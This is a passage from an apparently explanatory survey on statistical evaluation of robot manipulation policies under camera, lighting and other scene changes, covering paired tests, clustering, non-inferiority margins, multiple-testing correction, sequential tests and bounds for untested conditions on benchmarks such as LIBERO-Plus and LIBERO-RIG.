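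In larger tests, pairing reduces the number of episodes needed because it removes the effect of easy and hard starting states. If moving the camera turns 12% of episodes from success to failure and 2% from failure to success, about 110 pairs are enough to detect the drop from 90% to 80%, compared with 200 unpaired episodes per condition. Pairing doesn't reduce the number needed if success in one condition is independent of success in the other.

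As the repeated HUGSIM drives showed, the same starting state doesn't guarantee the same episode. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on ten LIBERO tasks with the same seed and graphics card model but different CPUs. The simulator's internal state diverged in all ten tasks, and in five the images and actions diverged too. In a separate trace of one task, the states differed from the first step, the images from step 54 and the actions from step 58, and by step 88 the recorded success also differed. Some of the losses and gains in a paired test are therefore not caused by the camera change. Running the nominal condition twice shows how many to expect.

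Pairing can also determine whether a difference between two policies is significant. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested all their own policies on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one episode per task. Two versions of a policy, which differed only in the network that supplied their training targets, scored 58.6% and 55.6%, a gap of 46 episodes. This difference is not significant if the results are treated as unpaired. A paired test would find it significant if one version succeeded where the other failed on fewer than about 550 tasks, but the two percentages are not enough to tell whether that was the case.

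### What published scores can prove

Jiang and colleagues applied this last point to published papers whose new policy scored higher than the previous best. They checked whether the gain would be significant under at least one set of individual outcomes consistent with both scores, and whether it would be significant under every such set.

Suppose the previous best policy on one LIBERO suite succeeded in 480 of 500 episodes. By the audit's formulas, a new policy with 481 or 482 successes can't be significantly better, whichever episodes it failed, and one with 490 or more must be. Between 483 and 489, significance depends on which episodes each policy failed. The lower limit of 483 is lenient because it relies on a large-sample approximation. If the new policy succeeds in three episodes that the old one failed, and the other outcomes are the same, the audit's rule counts the improvement as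 significant, but an exact one-sided test gives p = 0.125.

Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO were provably significant. The share was 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, three other simulated benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 having fewer published results, which leaves wider gaps between scores. The audit doesn't show that the other 80% of LIBERO records are false. Many could prove significant if their papers published the outcome of each episode, so the audit recommends that benchmarks require those outcomes.

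Success rates for one class of change are less certain than a benchmark total because they come from fewer episodes. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its small policy beat the strongest earlier one by 4.7 points over the whole Spatial suite of LIBERO-Plus, with an interval from 2.9 to 6.5. On changed starting poses of the arm, its lead over the best rival was 5.7 points, but the interval ran from −1.7 to 13.0 because a single class has only about 340 episodes per suite.

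### Episodes that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that episodes are independent. Suppose the 20 episodes cover four tasks with five starting states each, and all five failures with the moved camera occurred in the same task, perhaps because it involves a small object near the edge of the picture. The experiment then shows that moving the camera makes the planner fail on one of the four tasks, and more episodes on those tasks would mostly repeat that finding. With four new tasks, the planner might succeed in all 20 episodes or in only 10.

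Statisticians call this clustering. If each task contributes $m$ episodes and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes on the same task, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In the example, $m$ is 5 and $\rho$ is 1, so the 20 episodes provide only as much information as four independent ones. A paired test that treats each task as one observation cannot give a p-value below 0.125, because four tasks allow only 16 patterns of losses and gains.

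Cui and colleagues measured how much this matters in LIBERO-RIG. Pooled over eight policies and all classes, success at the middle severity level was 76.7% in 168,000 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 76.5% to 76.9%. With the task as the independent unit, it runs from 74.2% to 78.9%, which is about twelve times as wide. The 168,000 episodes therefore give about the same precision as roughly 1,200 independent ones. By the formula above, a correlation of only about 0.03 is enough to widen the interval this much, because each of the 40 tasks contributes about 4,200 episodes.

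Cui and colleagues computed the wider interval with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws ten tasks at random from the ten in a suite, with replacement, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all episodes of each chosen task, recalculates the success rate, and repeats the process 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare policies, the program must use the same draw for all of them, so that each is scored on the same tasks. On the Goal suite, π0.5 ranked first in 99% of shared draws but in only 83% when each policy had a separate draw. Cui and colleagues caution that ten tasks are few for this method, so their intervals may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

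Lee and colleagues appear to take the opposite view. They defend LIBERO-Plus's practice of running each altered task only once by pointing out that each original task has about 250 altered versions. A suite total therefore combines about 2,500 episodes, and they estimate that its standard error is below one percentage point.

They are right that running 250 versions once each gives a more precise average than running 50 versions five times each, because repeats of one version share its particular difficulty. But the 250 versions also share a task, which the standard error does not account for. If outcomes within a task had the same correlation of 0.03 as in LIBERO-RIG, the standard error for the Spatial suite would rise from 0.6 to about 1.7 points. Comparing two policies on the same tasks would cancel some of this added error, but it requires individual outcomes, which Lee and colleagues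 note are unavailable for the earlier policies. Running each version once also cannot show whether a planner would succeed on that version again, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboSeed*.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. The audit by Jiang and colleagues treats a benchmark's tasks as fixed, which suits the question of whether a policy is better on exactly those tasks. A claim about similar tasks in general has to allow for the choice of tasks, which usually widens the interval. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) likewise notes that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, however many trials are run. In the benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the previous one left. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as the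 unit or modelling the dependence between jobs.

### Showing that a change does little harm

The paired test on the moved camera gave p = 0.375, which does not rule out a drop, since the interval for the drop extends to 38 points. Many papers would report this result as "no significant drop", but a result can also be non-significant because there were too few episodes. With only two episodes per condition, for example, no drop could be significant, however bad the planner was.

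To show that a change is nearly harmless, an experimenter has to decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. If the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin, the experimenter can rule out any larger loss at the chosen level of confidence. If the whole interval lies above it, the change does more harm than is acceptable. With a margin of 5 points, the moved-camera example is undecided, because its interval runs from a gain to a loss of far more than 5 points.

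Cui and colleagues set their margin at 5% of nominal success, so the interval for the ratio of altered to nominal success had to lie entirely above 0.95. The mildest level of LIBERO-RIG passed, with a ratio of 0.981 and an interval from 0.978 to 0.984. The next level failed, with a ratio of 0.907 and an interval from 0.896 to 0.916. It would also have failed a 10% margin, because its interval extends below 0.90.

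That pass applies to the average over all policies and classes, so a single class can still lower a particular policy's success at this level. On the Object suite, X-VLA's success fell from 97.8% to 37.6% when the scene camera moved 5 degrees around the workspace, the mildest level for that class. A per-class table therefore needs a separate non-inferiority test for each class.

If a planner truly succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions, an experimenter needs about 565 unpaired episodes per condition for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point drop in success rate. With paired episodes, about 160 pairs are enough if the outcome differs between conditions in only 5% of them. Few tests on real robots are this large, so most can reveal a severe weakness but can't establish robustness.

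### Testing many classes

A table with many classes is likely to contain a false alarm. If an experimenter tests lighting, background, distractors and viewpoint each at the 5% level, and none has an effect, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 19%. With 22 kinds of change, as in LIBERO-MOR, it would be about 68%. Both figures assume independent tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits that get less strict. Suppose the four classes give p-values of 0.004 for viewpoint, 0.015 for distractors, 0.03 for background and 0.2 for lighting. The first three limits are 0.05/4 = 0.0125, 0.05/3 = 0.0167 and 0.05/2 = 0.025. Viewpoint and distractors pass, but background fails and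 the procedure stops there, even though 0.03 would count as significant if that class were tested alone.

Cui and colleagues applied Holm's method to all 55 pairs of classes in LIBERO-RIG and found a significant difference in 35. The size of a difference did not reliably predict whether it was significant. At the middle severity level, average success under turned scene cameras and under altered control rates differed by 19 points, but the adjusted p-value was 0.078 because some policies did worse under one and some under the other. Two other classes differed by only 2.3 points, but the difference was significant because it was so consistent across policies and suites.

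### Summaries that disagree

In the moved-camera example, the absolute drop is 15 points and the ratio to nominal is 15/18, or 83%. Both summaries are reasonable, but they can rank two planners differently. The table shows LIBERO-RIG's results for X-VLA and another policy, MolmoAct, with the scene camera moved.

| Policy | Nominal | Camera moved | Absolute drop | Ratio to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
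| X-VLA | 97.6% | 29.5% | 68.1 points | 30% |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 21.5% | 63.0 points | 25% |

MolmoAct has the smaller drop, partly because its nominal success rate was lower. X-VLA keeps a larger share of its successes and also succeeds more often in absolute terms. For someone choosing a planner for a room where the camera may move, the success rate under that change matters most. The drop and the share kept are more useful for studying what caused a failure, but both are hard to interpret when nominal success is low.

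Combining several classes into one number creates more ways for results to disagree. The next table compares three policies from LIBERO-RIG. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT trained further on LIBERO-Plus's changes, including those of viewpoint.

| Summary | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all eleven classes | **84.6%** | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Average over the four camera classes | 80.3% | **83.0%** | 82.5% |
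| Worst of the eleven classes | **67.4%** | 41.9% | 60.8% |
| Largest turn of the scene camera passed | **15°** | 10° | **15°** |
| Largest move of the scene camera passed | 10° | 10° | **20°** |

Each policy comes first or joint first on at least one line. Cosmos Policy beats OFT-Plus on both averages, but its success rate in its worst class is much lower because it performs poorly when the controller runs at an unfamiliar rate. That weakness matters to someone about to install the policy on different hardware, but not to someone who cares only about cameras.

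The success rate of the worst class is a natural summary for safety, but small tests tend to underestimate it. If a planner's true success rate is 80% in each of seven classes, and each class has 20 episodes, the lowest of the seven measured rates will average about 67%. An experimenter who wants to quote the worst class's rate should measure it again on new episodes.

The last two lines of the table give the harshest level each policy passed before its first failure, where passing means at least 80% success. This summary is the easiest to use in practice because an engineer can compare it with how far a camera mount might slip, but it leaves out all results beyond the first failure. For example, π0.5 and X-VLA passed up to the same level of wrist-camera change, although their average success rates over all levels were 67.4% and 82.3%, respectively.

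Measured tolerance also depends on the pass mark. Cui and colleagues give a second pass mark, 90% of a policy's own nominal success rate. X-VLA tolerates a 2-degree turn of the scene camera under the 80% rule but not under the relative rule. MolmoAct passes under both, because its lower nominal rate gives it a lower relative pass mark. Cui and colleagues also flag every entry decided by a rate within 2 points of the pass mark. In a 20-episode test, a planner with a true success rate of exactly 80% would miss an 80% pass mark 37% of the time.

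Averaging success rates across classes requires a choice of weights. LIBERO-Plus has about 1,600 viewpoint tasks and about 1,100 each for lighting and background. Ma and colleagues tested a policy called ABot-M0 and measured success rates of 65.7% on viewpoint, 94.9% on lighting and 94.1% on background. The average is 82.4% over episodes and 84.9% over classes, because the hardest class has the most episodes. The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose planner A scores 70% on viewpoint and 85% on each of the other two classes, while planner B scores 78% and 80%. With these numbers of tasks, A leads by 80.0% to 79.3% when each class counts equally, but B leads by 79.2% to 78.7% when each episode counts equally.

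Neither set of weights reflects how often cameras move or lights change in any particular building. Those frequencies make better weights if they are known. Otherwise, the per-class rates are more informative than their average.

### Stopping a test early

Large samples are hard to collect on real robots, so an evaluator may want to run 20 pairs, look at the result, and continue only if it is unclear. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If there is no real difference, testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result gives a false alarm about 14% of the time.

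Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising the false-alarm rate. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a sequential test for yes-or-no outcomes that needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier ones. They designed it to compare two policies but note that it can also compare one policy under two sets of conditions, which a per-class test requires.

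A later test, N-SCORE, also handles partial credit and other scores between 0 and 1. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running total of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. To test for a drop, the evaluator updates it after each pair of episodes:

$$X_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{nominal}} - r_{\text{changed}})\bigr)\,X_{\text{old}},$$

where $r$ is the score of an episode and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair counts. If the change does no harm, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and report a drop as soon as it does.

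In the moved-camera example with $\xi = 0.5$, each lost episode multiplies $X$ by 1.5, the gained one halves it, and the other pairs leave it unchanged. After 20 pairs, $X$ is $1.5^4 \times 0.5 \approx 2.5$, well below 20. Reaching 20 would take eight losses without a gain. With $\xi = 1$ it would take only five, but one gained episode would reduce $X$ to zero permanently. N-SCORE adjusts $\xi$ based on the pairs already seen.

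Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to existing comparisons of two policies on five real-robot tasks, which had used 500 trials. STEP would have needed 376 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and N-SCORE 286 with partial credit. In simulation, STEP would have needed 1,280 of 2,000 trials and N-SCORE 598. Most of the further reduction came from partial credit, since an older sequential method that used it needed only 260 trials on the real robot. Partial credit also changes what the test measures, because a planner that gets further through a task on average doesn't necessarily finish it more often.

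Sequential tests still assume independent trials, so clustering affects them as well. An evaluator who finishes one task before starting the next might stop before reaching the tasks that the change affects most. Mixing the tasks in random order reduces this risk. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a careful protocol from a team at the Toyota Research Institute, which runs a fixed 50 trials on the real robot or 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition. The team runs the policies in random order from each starting state, and the evaluators don't know which policy is running.

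### A row in the per-class table

The most useful thing to publish is the outcome of every episode, labelled with its task, starting state and condition, because readers can recalculate every other figure from it. A results table should still allow them to judge each class without doing so. The row for the moved camera would contain these fields, shown here as a list:

| Field | Entry in the example |
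|---|---|
| Class, condition and severity | Viewpoint; scene camera moved, with the distance and angle |
| Planner and success test | Exact version of the planner; the success rule and time limit |
| Tasks and starting states | 4 tasks, 5 starting states each, the same in both conditions |
| Successes, nominal and changed | 18 of 20; 15 of 20 |
| 95% intervals, episodes treated as independent | 70% to 97%; 53% to 89% |
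| Absolute drop, with unpaired interval | 15 points (−9 to 38) |
| Ratio to nominal | 83% |
| Paired outcomes | 4 lost, 1 gained; p = 0.375 |
| Results by task | All 5 failures with the moved camera in one task |
| Margin and verdict | 5 points; undecided |
| Other classes tested, and correction | Their number; Holm's method |
| Stopping rule | 20 pairs, fixed in advance |
| Excluded or invalid episodes | Number and reason; none in the example |

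## What may be concluded about conditions that were not tested?

A per-class table covers only the conditions that were tested, and a robot in use will meet others. The table's results are evidence about those other conditions only if robustness to one change carries over to another, or if some assumption relates the new condition to the tested ones. So far there is little evidence that robustness carries over between classes of change. The available assumptions mostly put a lower bound on the planner's success rate and are not enough to predict the rate itself.

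### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

The most detailed evidence comes from OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further from its released weights on more than 20,000 successful trajectories in scenes altered with LIBERO-Plus's changes. On LIBERO-Plus, its developers' own benchmark, OFT-Plus had a success rate of 92.8% under changed viewpoints and 89.3% under image noise. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained jointly on the four original suites scored 55.6% and 78.6%, respectively.

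*LIBERO-Plus* describes these gains as robustness to unseen variations. The individual test scenes may have been new to OFT-Plus, but the types of change were not, because its training scenes came from the benchmark's own scene generator. Most other policies tested on LIBERO-Plus face a harder test. The policy in *StarVLA-α* (2026), for example, learned only from standard LIBERO demonstrations, so its score measures transfer to altered scenes, whereas OFT-Plus's score partly measures how well it fitted a training set designed for robustness.

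LIBERO-RIG is a better test of OFT-Plus because eight of its eleven classes were absent from the extra training.

| Class of change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Scene camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Field of view changed | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot base moved | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Table raised or lowered | 80.3% | 78.5% |
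| Average of the eight classes outside the extra training | 77.5% | 77.3% |

OFT-Plus did better than OpenVLA-OFT in all three scene-camera classes, but stayed within 2 points of it in each of the other eight. If OFT-Plus had learned something general about viewpoints, it should also have coped better when its wrist camera shifted, and it did not. Cui and colleagues conclude that robustness training helps only with the classes of change it includes. Their conclusion is based on one pair of policies, though the pattern is very consistent.

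The gains may not even extend to another benchmark's version of the same class of change. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests, OFT-Plus averaged 59.2% success under static changes and 63.8% under runtime ones, while the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT averaged 59.3% and 64.3%. Both scored 0.0% under the static camera change on the Goal suite. This may be because the change disturbed the wrist view, which OFT-Plus's training never varied. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in 43.3% of the same episodes, which suggests that the scene camera was not the only one that moved.

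Training on more changes can also reduce performance elsewhere. Before finalising LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The policy handled camera changes better on the two suites that supplied the replays, but it did not improve on faults that leave the images unchanged. Its nominal success on the Long suite fell to 69%. A second training mixture brought that back to 85% but lost most of the improvement on camera changes. Neither version beat the original policy overall.

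A more direct way to measure carry-over is to leave one type of change out of training and then test on it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) did this with a robot world model that had learned from replays of failed actions. For each type of failure, the experimenters removed all its replays and kept the rest. The benefit of training partly carried over to two of the omitted types, a grip that was too weak and an early release. A third type, objects slipping while being carried, produced too few failures to judge. The same design would work for lighting, background and viewpoint, although the study did not test changes of appearance, and would take one extra training run for each type of change.

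Planners seem to adapt to new tasks more easily when they have already met the type of change in training. The version of π0.5 that learned to avoid obstacles trained on only ten trajectories for each of eight tasks, and it also succeeded on tasks outside that set.

### Does a benchmark score carry over to similar conditions?

Untested conditions may look ordinary. In a June 2026 audit, Jiang and colleagues asked what a high benchmark score implies about a policy's wider abilities, and they used a deliberately limited policy to answer part of that question.

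This policy, called a probe, has 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It combines a DINOv2 image network with a small network that outputs actions. It does not take instructions as input. Instead, each LIBERO task has a number, and the probe looks up a learned vector for that number.

| Benchmark | Probe | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
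| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

A policy can therefore score near the top of LIBERO even if it cannot follow any new instruction. The probe's scores are slightly inflated, because Jiang and colleagues tuned it for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions on that suite. They add that other high-scoring policies may have broad abilities, but the LIBERO score alone doesn't show that they do.

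In their second check, Jiang and colleagues kept every test condition within the range covered in training. They used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives a robot arm five instructions in a row and scores the average number of tasks it completes before its first failure. In the training data, the coloured blocks on the table start in many different poses, but the official test always uses the same ones. When they drew new poses from the training range, X-VLA's score fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, lost 0.75 and 0.50. New block poses are not a nuisance change, because they require new motions, but the result shows that about a quarter of a policy's score can depend on one fixed arrangement of blocks.

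Scores barely changed when the audit redrew test sets from the same narrow distribution. New LIBERO starting states from the official generator changed the success rates of three policies by less than a percentage point over 10,000 episodes each, and new CALVIN task sequences changed scores by at most 0.11. These policies had evidently not memorised individual test episodes. A LIBERO score is good evidence about other starting states of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about conditions the generator never produces.

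A third example, a block-stacking task from SimplerEnv, involves vision more directly. The two strongest of four policies handled a reversed instruction, but their success dropped sharply when the target block stood on another block instead of on the table. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may act as if every block is on the table, which a test with all the blocks on the table would not reveal.

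### Not applicable, not run, invalid or failed

An empty cell or a zero in a results table can mean several things, and the difference affects any conclusion about the missing condition.

| Entry | Meaning | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The change makes no sense for this task | Table height in two LIBERO-RIG suites, whose simulated tables cannot move | Leave it out for every planner |
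| Not run | The test was possible, but nobody did it | LingBot-VA on three of the four LIBERO suites | Show a dash and give bounds |
| Invalid | Something other than the planner decided the outcome | A lost connection between policy and simulator | Repeat the run, or treat it as not run |
| Failed | The planner had a fair attempt and did not succeed | A time-out, or a stop for unsafe motion | Count it as zero |

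The label "not applicable" is often legitimate. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) uses LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that defines each change only for tasks where it is meaningful. Averages that cover different tasks still need to be compared with care. In LIBERO-RIG, the table-height average covers only the two suites with adjustable tables. Restricting any other class to those suites would shift a policy's average by −5 to +12 points, depending on the policy and the class. The table-height average can therefore look better or worse than another class's just because it covers fewer suites.

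An invalid run can easily be mistaken for a failure. In preliminary tests for LIBERO-RIG, MolmoAct had no successes in 48 combinations of condition and task because a fault had dropped the connection to the policy. Cui and colleagues set these results aside and repeated the runs. A string of zeros is easy to notice, but a fault that lowered success from 80% to 60% could go unnoticed. Successful episodes also need to be checked for faults, because discarding faulty runs only when they failed tends to raise the score.

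An average can be misleading when most of the tests are missing. LingBot-VA's average of 69.7% would put it seventh among the nine policies in LIBERO-RIG, but that figure comes entirely from the Long suite, the hardest one. On that suite at the middle severity level, LingBot-VA did not differ significantly from π0.5, the leading policy. Cui and colleagues therefore leave LingBot-VA out of the ranking.

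Removing one class can have a similar effect. Over all eleven classes in LIBERO-RIG, π0.5 leads Cosmos Policy by almost 4 points. Without the class for altered control rates, π0.5 averages 84.6% and Cosmos Policy 84.7%. A reader who saw only the ten-class averages could not tell that π0.5 leads when the eleventh class is included.

Ma and colleagues set rules for missing measurements in RoboSeed, their framework for comparing robot policies. They show a missing measurement as a dash, never as a zero, and do not spread its weight over the remaining measurements. They withhold any total that lacks a required part, and separately report what share of the total's weight they did measure. For example, one policy has 84% coverage and no overall score because nobody had measured its memory needs or response time. These rules prevent a planner from rising in a ranking because its worst test is missing.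 They also discard information, since partial results still limit what the full average could be.

### Bounds for missing classes

Suppose a benchmark has eight classes of change, and a planner averages 0.80 on the six that someone ran. A success rate cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the eight-class average must lie between

$$\frac{6 \times 0.80 + 2 \times 0}{8} = 0.60 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{6 \times 0.80 + 2 \times 1}{8} = 0.85.$$

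Reporting the 0.80 average from six classes as the overall result assumes that the two untested classes also average 0.80. If a second planner averages 0.74 on all eight classes, the available results are not enough to tell which planner is better.

These bounds hold only if the measured average is exact. If its confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84, the range for the full average widens to between 0.57 and 0.88. The same calculation applies to a RoboSeed score that averages success in clean and randomised scenes. The released version of the policy LingBot-VLA 2.0 succeeded in 89.7% of clean episodes and has no result for randomised ones, so its score must be between 44.9% and 94.9%.

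Further assumptions narrow the range. If we assume that both missing classes reach at least 0.40, the lower limit rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The 0.40 needs justification, however, and expert judgement is not always enough. Before testing altered control rates, Cui and colleagues recorded a prediction that the effect would be mild, but at a quarter of the normal rate, success pooled over eight policies fell by 78 points.

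Results at other severity levels within the same class are a firmer basis for prediction. In LIBERO-RIG, success and severity were negatively correlated in 287 of the 292 combinations of policy, suite and class for which Cui and colleagues could calculate a correlation, leaving out control rates. It is therefore reasonable to expect that success with the camera turned by 12 degrees lies between the results for 10 and 15 degrees. This is not certain, since π0 did slightly better on one suite at the largest camera movement than at the second largest. The range between neighbouring results can also be too wide to help. On the Object suite, X-VLA lost more than half of its successes at the mildest camera movement, 5 degrees, so its result at 3 degrees is hard to guess.

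### New mixes of tested classes

When the new conditions are only a different mix of the tested ones, their average success can be calculated. If class $c$ has success rate $s_c$ and will make up a share $w_c$ of future episodes, expected success is

$$S_{\text{new}} = \sum_c w_c\, s_c.$$

Take ABot-M0's results on LIBERO-Plus, which average 84.9% when viewpoint, lighting and background count equally. In a building where 10% of episodes involved a changed viewpoint, 60% changed lighting and 30% a changed background, expected success would be

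$$0.1 \times 65.7\% + 0.6 \times 94.9\% + 0.3 \times 94.1\% = 91.7\%.$$

The rate measured for a class of changes applies to a new setting only if the changes there resemble those in the test. If cameras in a building move twice as far as they did in LIBERO-Plus, 65.7% is the wrong rate for camera changes. One can treat each severity level as a separate class if someone has measured how often each level occurs. An episode with both dim light and a moved camera belongs to neither class, and combined changes usually lower performance more than the separate results suggest.

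Reweighting cannot estimate the success rate under a condition that was not tested. Suppose 5% of episodes in the building involve glare from a window, which was not in the test, and the other 95% follow the mix above. Those 95% contribute $0.95 \times 91.7\% = 87.1\%$ to expected success. The glare episodes can add between 0 and 5 points, so expected success is between 87.1% and 92.1%. That may be precise enough for someone who needs only the overall average. But someone whose robot stands by the window needs the success rate under glare, which could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

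### Bounds when the shift is limited

Sometimes the class rates are unknown, but there is reason to think that the new mix of situations is close to the tested one. The total-variation distance measures how much two mixes $P$ and $Q$ differ:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common. If a test contained 60% daylight and 40% lamplight episodes, and the new mix has these shares reversed, the distance is 0.20. Success under the new mix is then at least

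$$S_Q \geq S_P - TV(P,Q).$$

If the success rate in the test is 0.90 and the distance between the tested and untested conditions is 0.20, the success rate in the untested conditions will be at least 0.70. For 100 test episodes with 90 successes, a distance of 0.20 means replacing 20 episodes with others. At worst, all 20 were successes and all their replacements are failures, which leaves 70 successes.

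The bound is cautious because it does not depend on which episodes change. If 20% of ABot-M0's episodes moved from the lighting class to the background class, its expected success rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, while a move to the viewpoint class would lower it by about 6 points. The bound allows for a drop of 20 points in both cases.

For wholly new conditions, the distance is 1 and the lower bound on success is zero. If $x$ stands for whole camera images, this happens even with tiny changes, because a camera turned by 2 degrees produces different images from an unmoved one. Yet π0.5 succeeded in 98.6% of LIBERO-RIG's Spatial episodes after such a turn, compared with 98.4% in the nominal condition. The bound is correct, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones.

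Describing the situations more coarsely makes the distance smaller, but the bound then assumes that the planner's success rate within each category stays the same. If the only categories are "daylight" and "lamplight", the bound fails when the lamps in the new building are much dimmer than those in the test. Measuring the distance also requires observations from the new setting, and running some episodes there may be a better use of the time.

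### Guarantees for new tasks

Some methods give a guarantee for untested tasks. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses "task" broadly to include the environment, so one task could be driving in a particular kind of weather. The evaluator chooses a required success rate, such as 80%, and the method gives a lower limit on the probability that the planner will reach this rate in a new task.

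The simplest case is one in which the evaluator knows the planner's true success rate in each of $n$ tasks, drawn at random, and all of them meet the requirement. With confidence $1-\delta$, the probability that a new task will fall short is at most

$$1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

A LIBERO suite has ten tasks. Even if a planner meets the requirement on all ten, its chance of failing on the next task could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it meets the requirement on 200 tasks, that limit falls to 2.3%, at 99% confidence.

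Each task's success rate is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore calculate a cautious lower limit for each task and count how many of these limits fall short of the requirement. Their formula allows for a few of the limits being wrong. With the confidence settings from their experiments and 200 tasks that all pass, it guarantees a probability of about 93% that a new task meets the requirement, compared with 97.7% if the rates were known exactly. To pass an 80% requirement, a planner would have to succeed in roughly 850 of a task's 1,000 episodes.

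The guarantee held in every test environment when checked against ten million simulated runs in each. None of those environments used camera images, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the type of input.

Conclusions about untested conditions depend on how the evaluator chose the test tasks. These must be independent draws from the same distribution as the tasks the planner will meet later. That distribution can have any shape, and nobody needs to know it. A benchmark does not meet this requirement if its designers chose five camera angles by hand, because those angles are not a random sample of the angles in any real building. An evaluator could come closer by listing the rooms where robots will work, drawing some at random and testing in those. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the case of a changed distribution to future work.

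The guarantee also concerns the planner's average success in a new task, so it does not rule out failure on any particular attempt. A robot that meets an 80% success requirement in a new warehouse may still drop the first box it picks up.

### The operational design domain

A developer can declare the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain, instead of trying to guarantee performance everywhere. The term comes from automated driving, where a domain might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. For a robot arm, it might specify a range of light levels, the largest permitted camera displacement and the types of table surface. The system should not operate outside its domain, so it needs a way to detect when it has left.

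Declaring a domain doesn't show that the system works throughout it. Suppose an engineer sets separate limits on the scene camera's angle, position and field of view, and on the wrist camera's mounting, each at the largest change under which π0.5 kept at least 80% success in LIBERO-RIG. The domain would then permit all four changes together, which nobody tested. If success were exactly 80% at each limit, and each change still cut success by the same proportion as it did alone, success would be only about 45% with all four at their limits.

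Testing combinations avoids this gap, at least when there are few dimensions. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) map a policy's operational design domain on a grid of sensor noise and action noise. They run independent episodes at each grid point. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy that stays safe only by stopping early still fails. They calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate from the number of failures, and include the point in the domain if this bound is acceptable.

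For example, suppose a failure rate of 5% is acceptable and the evaluator wants 90% confidence. A point then needs 45 episodes without a failure, because

$$0.95^{45} \approx 0.099.$$

The 90% confidence level applies to each point separately. On a grid of 25 points whose true failure rates were all just above 5%, an evaluator could expect to accept two or three by mistake. The method also gives no guarantee for conditions between the points, where the domain relies on the assumption that performance changes gradually. GS and colleagues tested policies that receive numerical measurements, and a similar map for a camera-based planner would need many more dimensions.

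### Hazards that nobody has thought of

Any declared domain will contain conditions that developers did not foresee, such as a reflection that appears only when the floor is wet and the sun is low. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which can arise even when every component works as designed. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly and reduce their risk. Under the standard, they must also search for unknown ones, for instance through long road tests and randomised simulation, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They must keep monitoring after release, since some hazards will appear only in use.

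Such a search is never complete, because a condition that occurs in one drive out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test drives. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the test log to estimate how much is still missing. It divides the number of kinds of condition that occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. If 12 kinds of condition appeared only once in 1,000 drives, roughly 1.2% of future drives will involve a kind that is not yet in the log. This assumes that future drives come from the same mix as the logged ones, and the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides conditions into kinds.

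If 1.2% of drives involve unknown conditions, the earlier bounds imply that average success can fall by at most 1.2 percentage points. A drop of that size may be tolerable for a robot that sorts parcels, but for a car it could mean a collision in one drive out of 83.

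## Can performance in an untested condition be predicted without running it?

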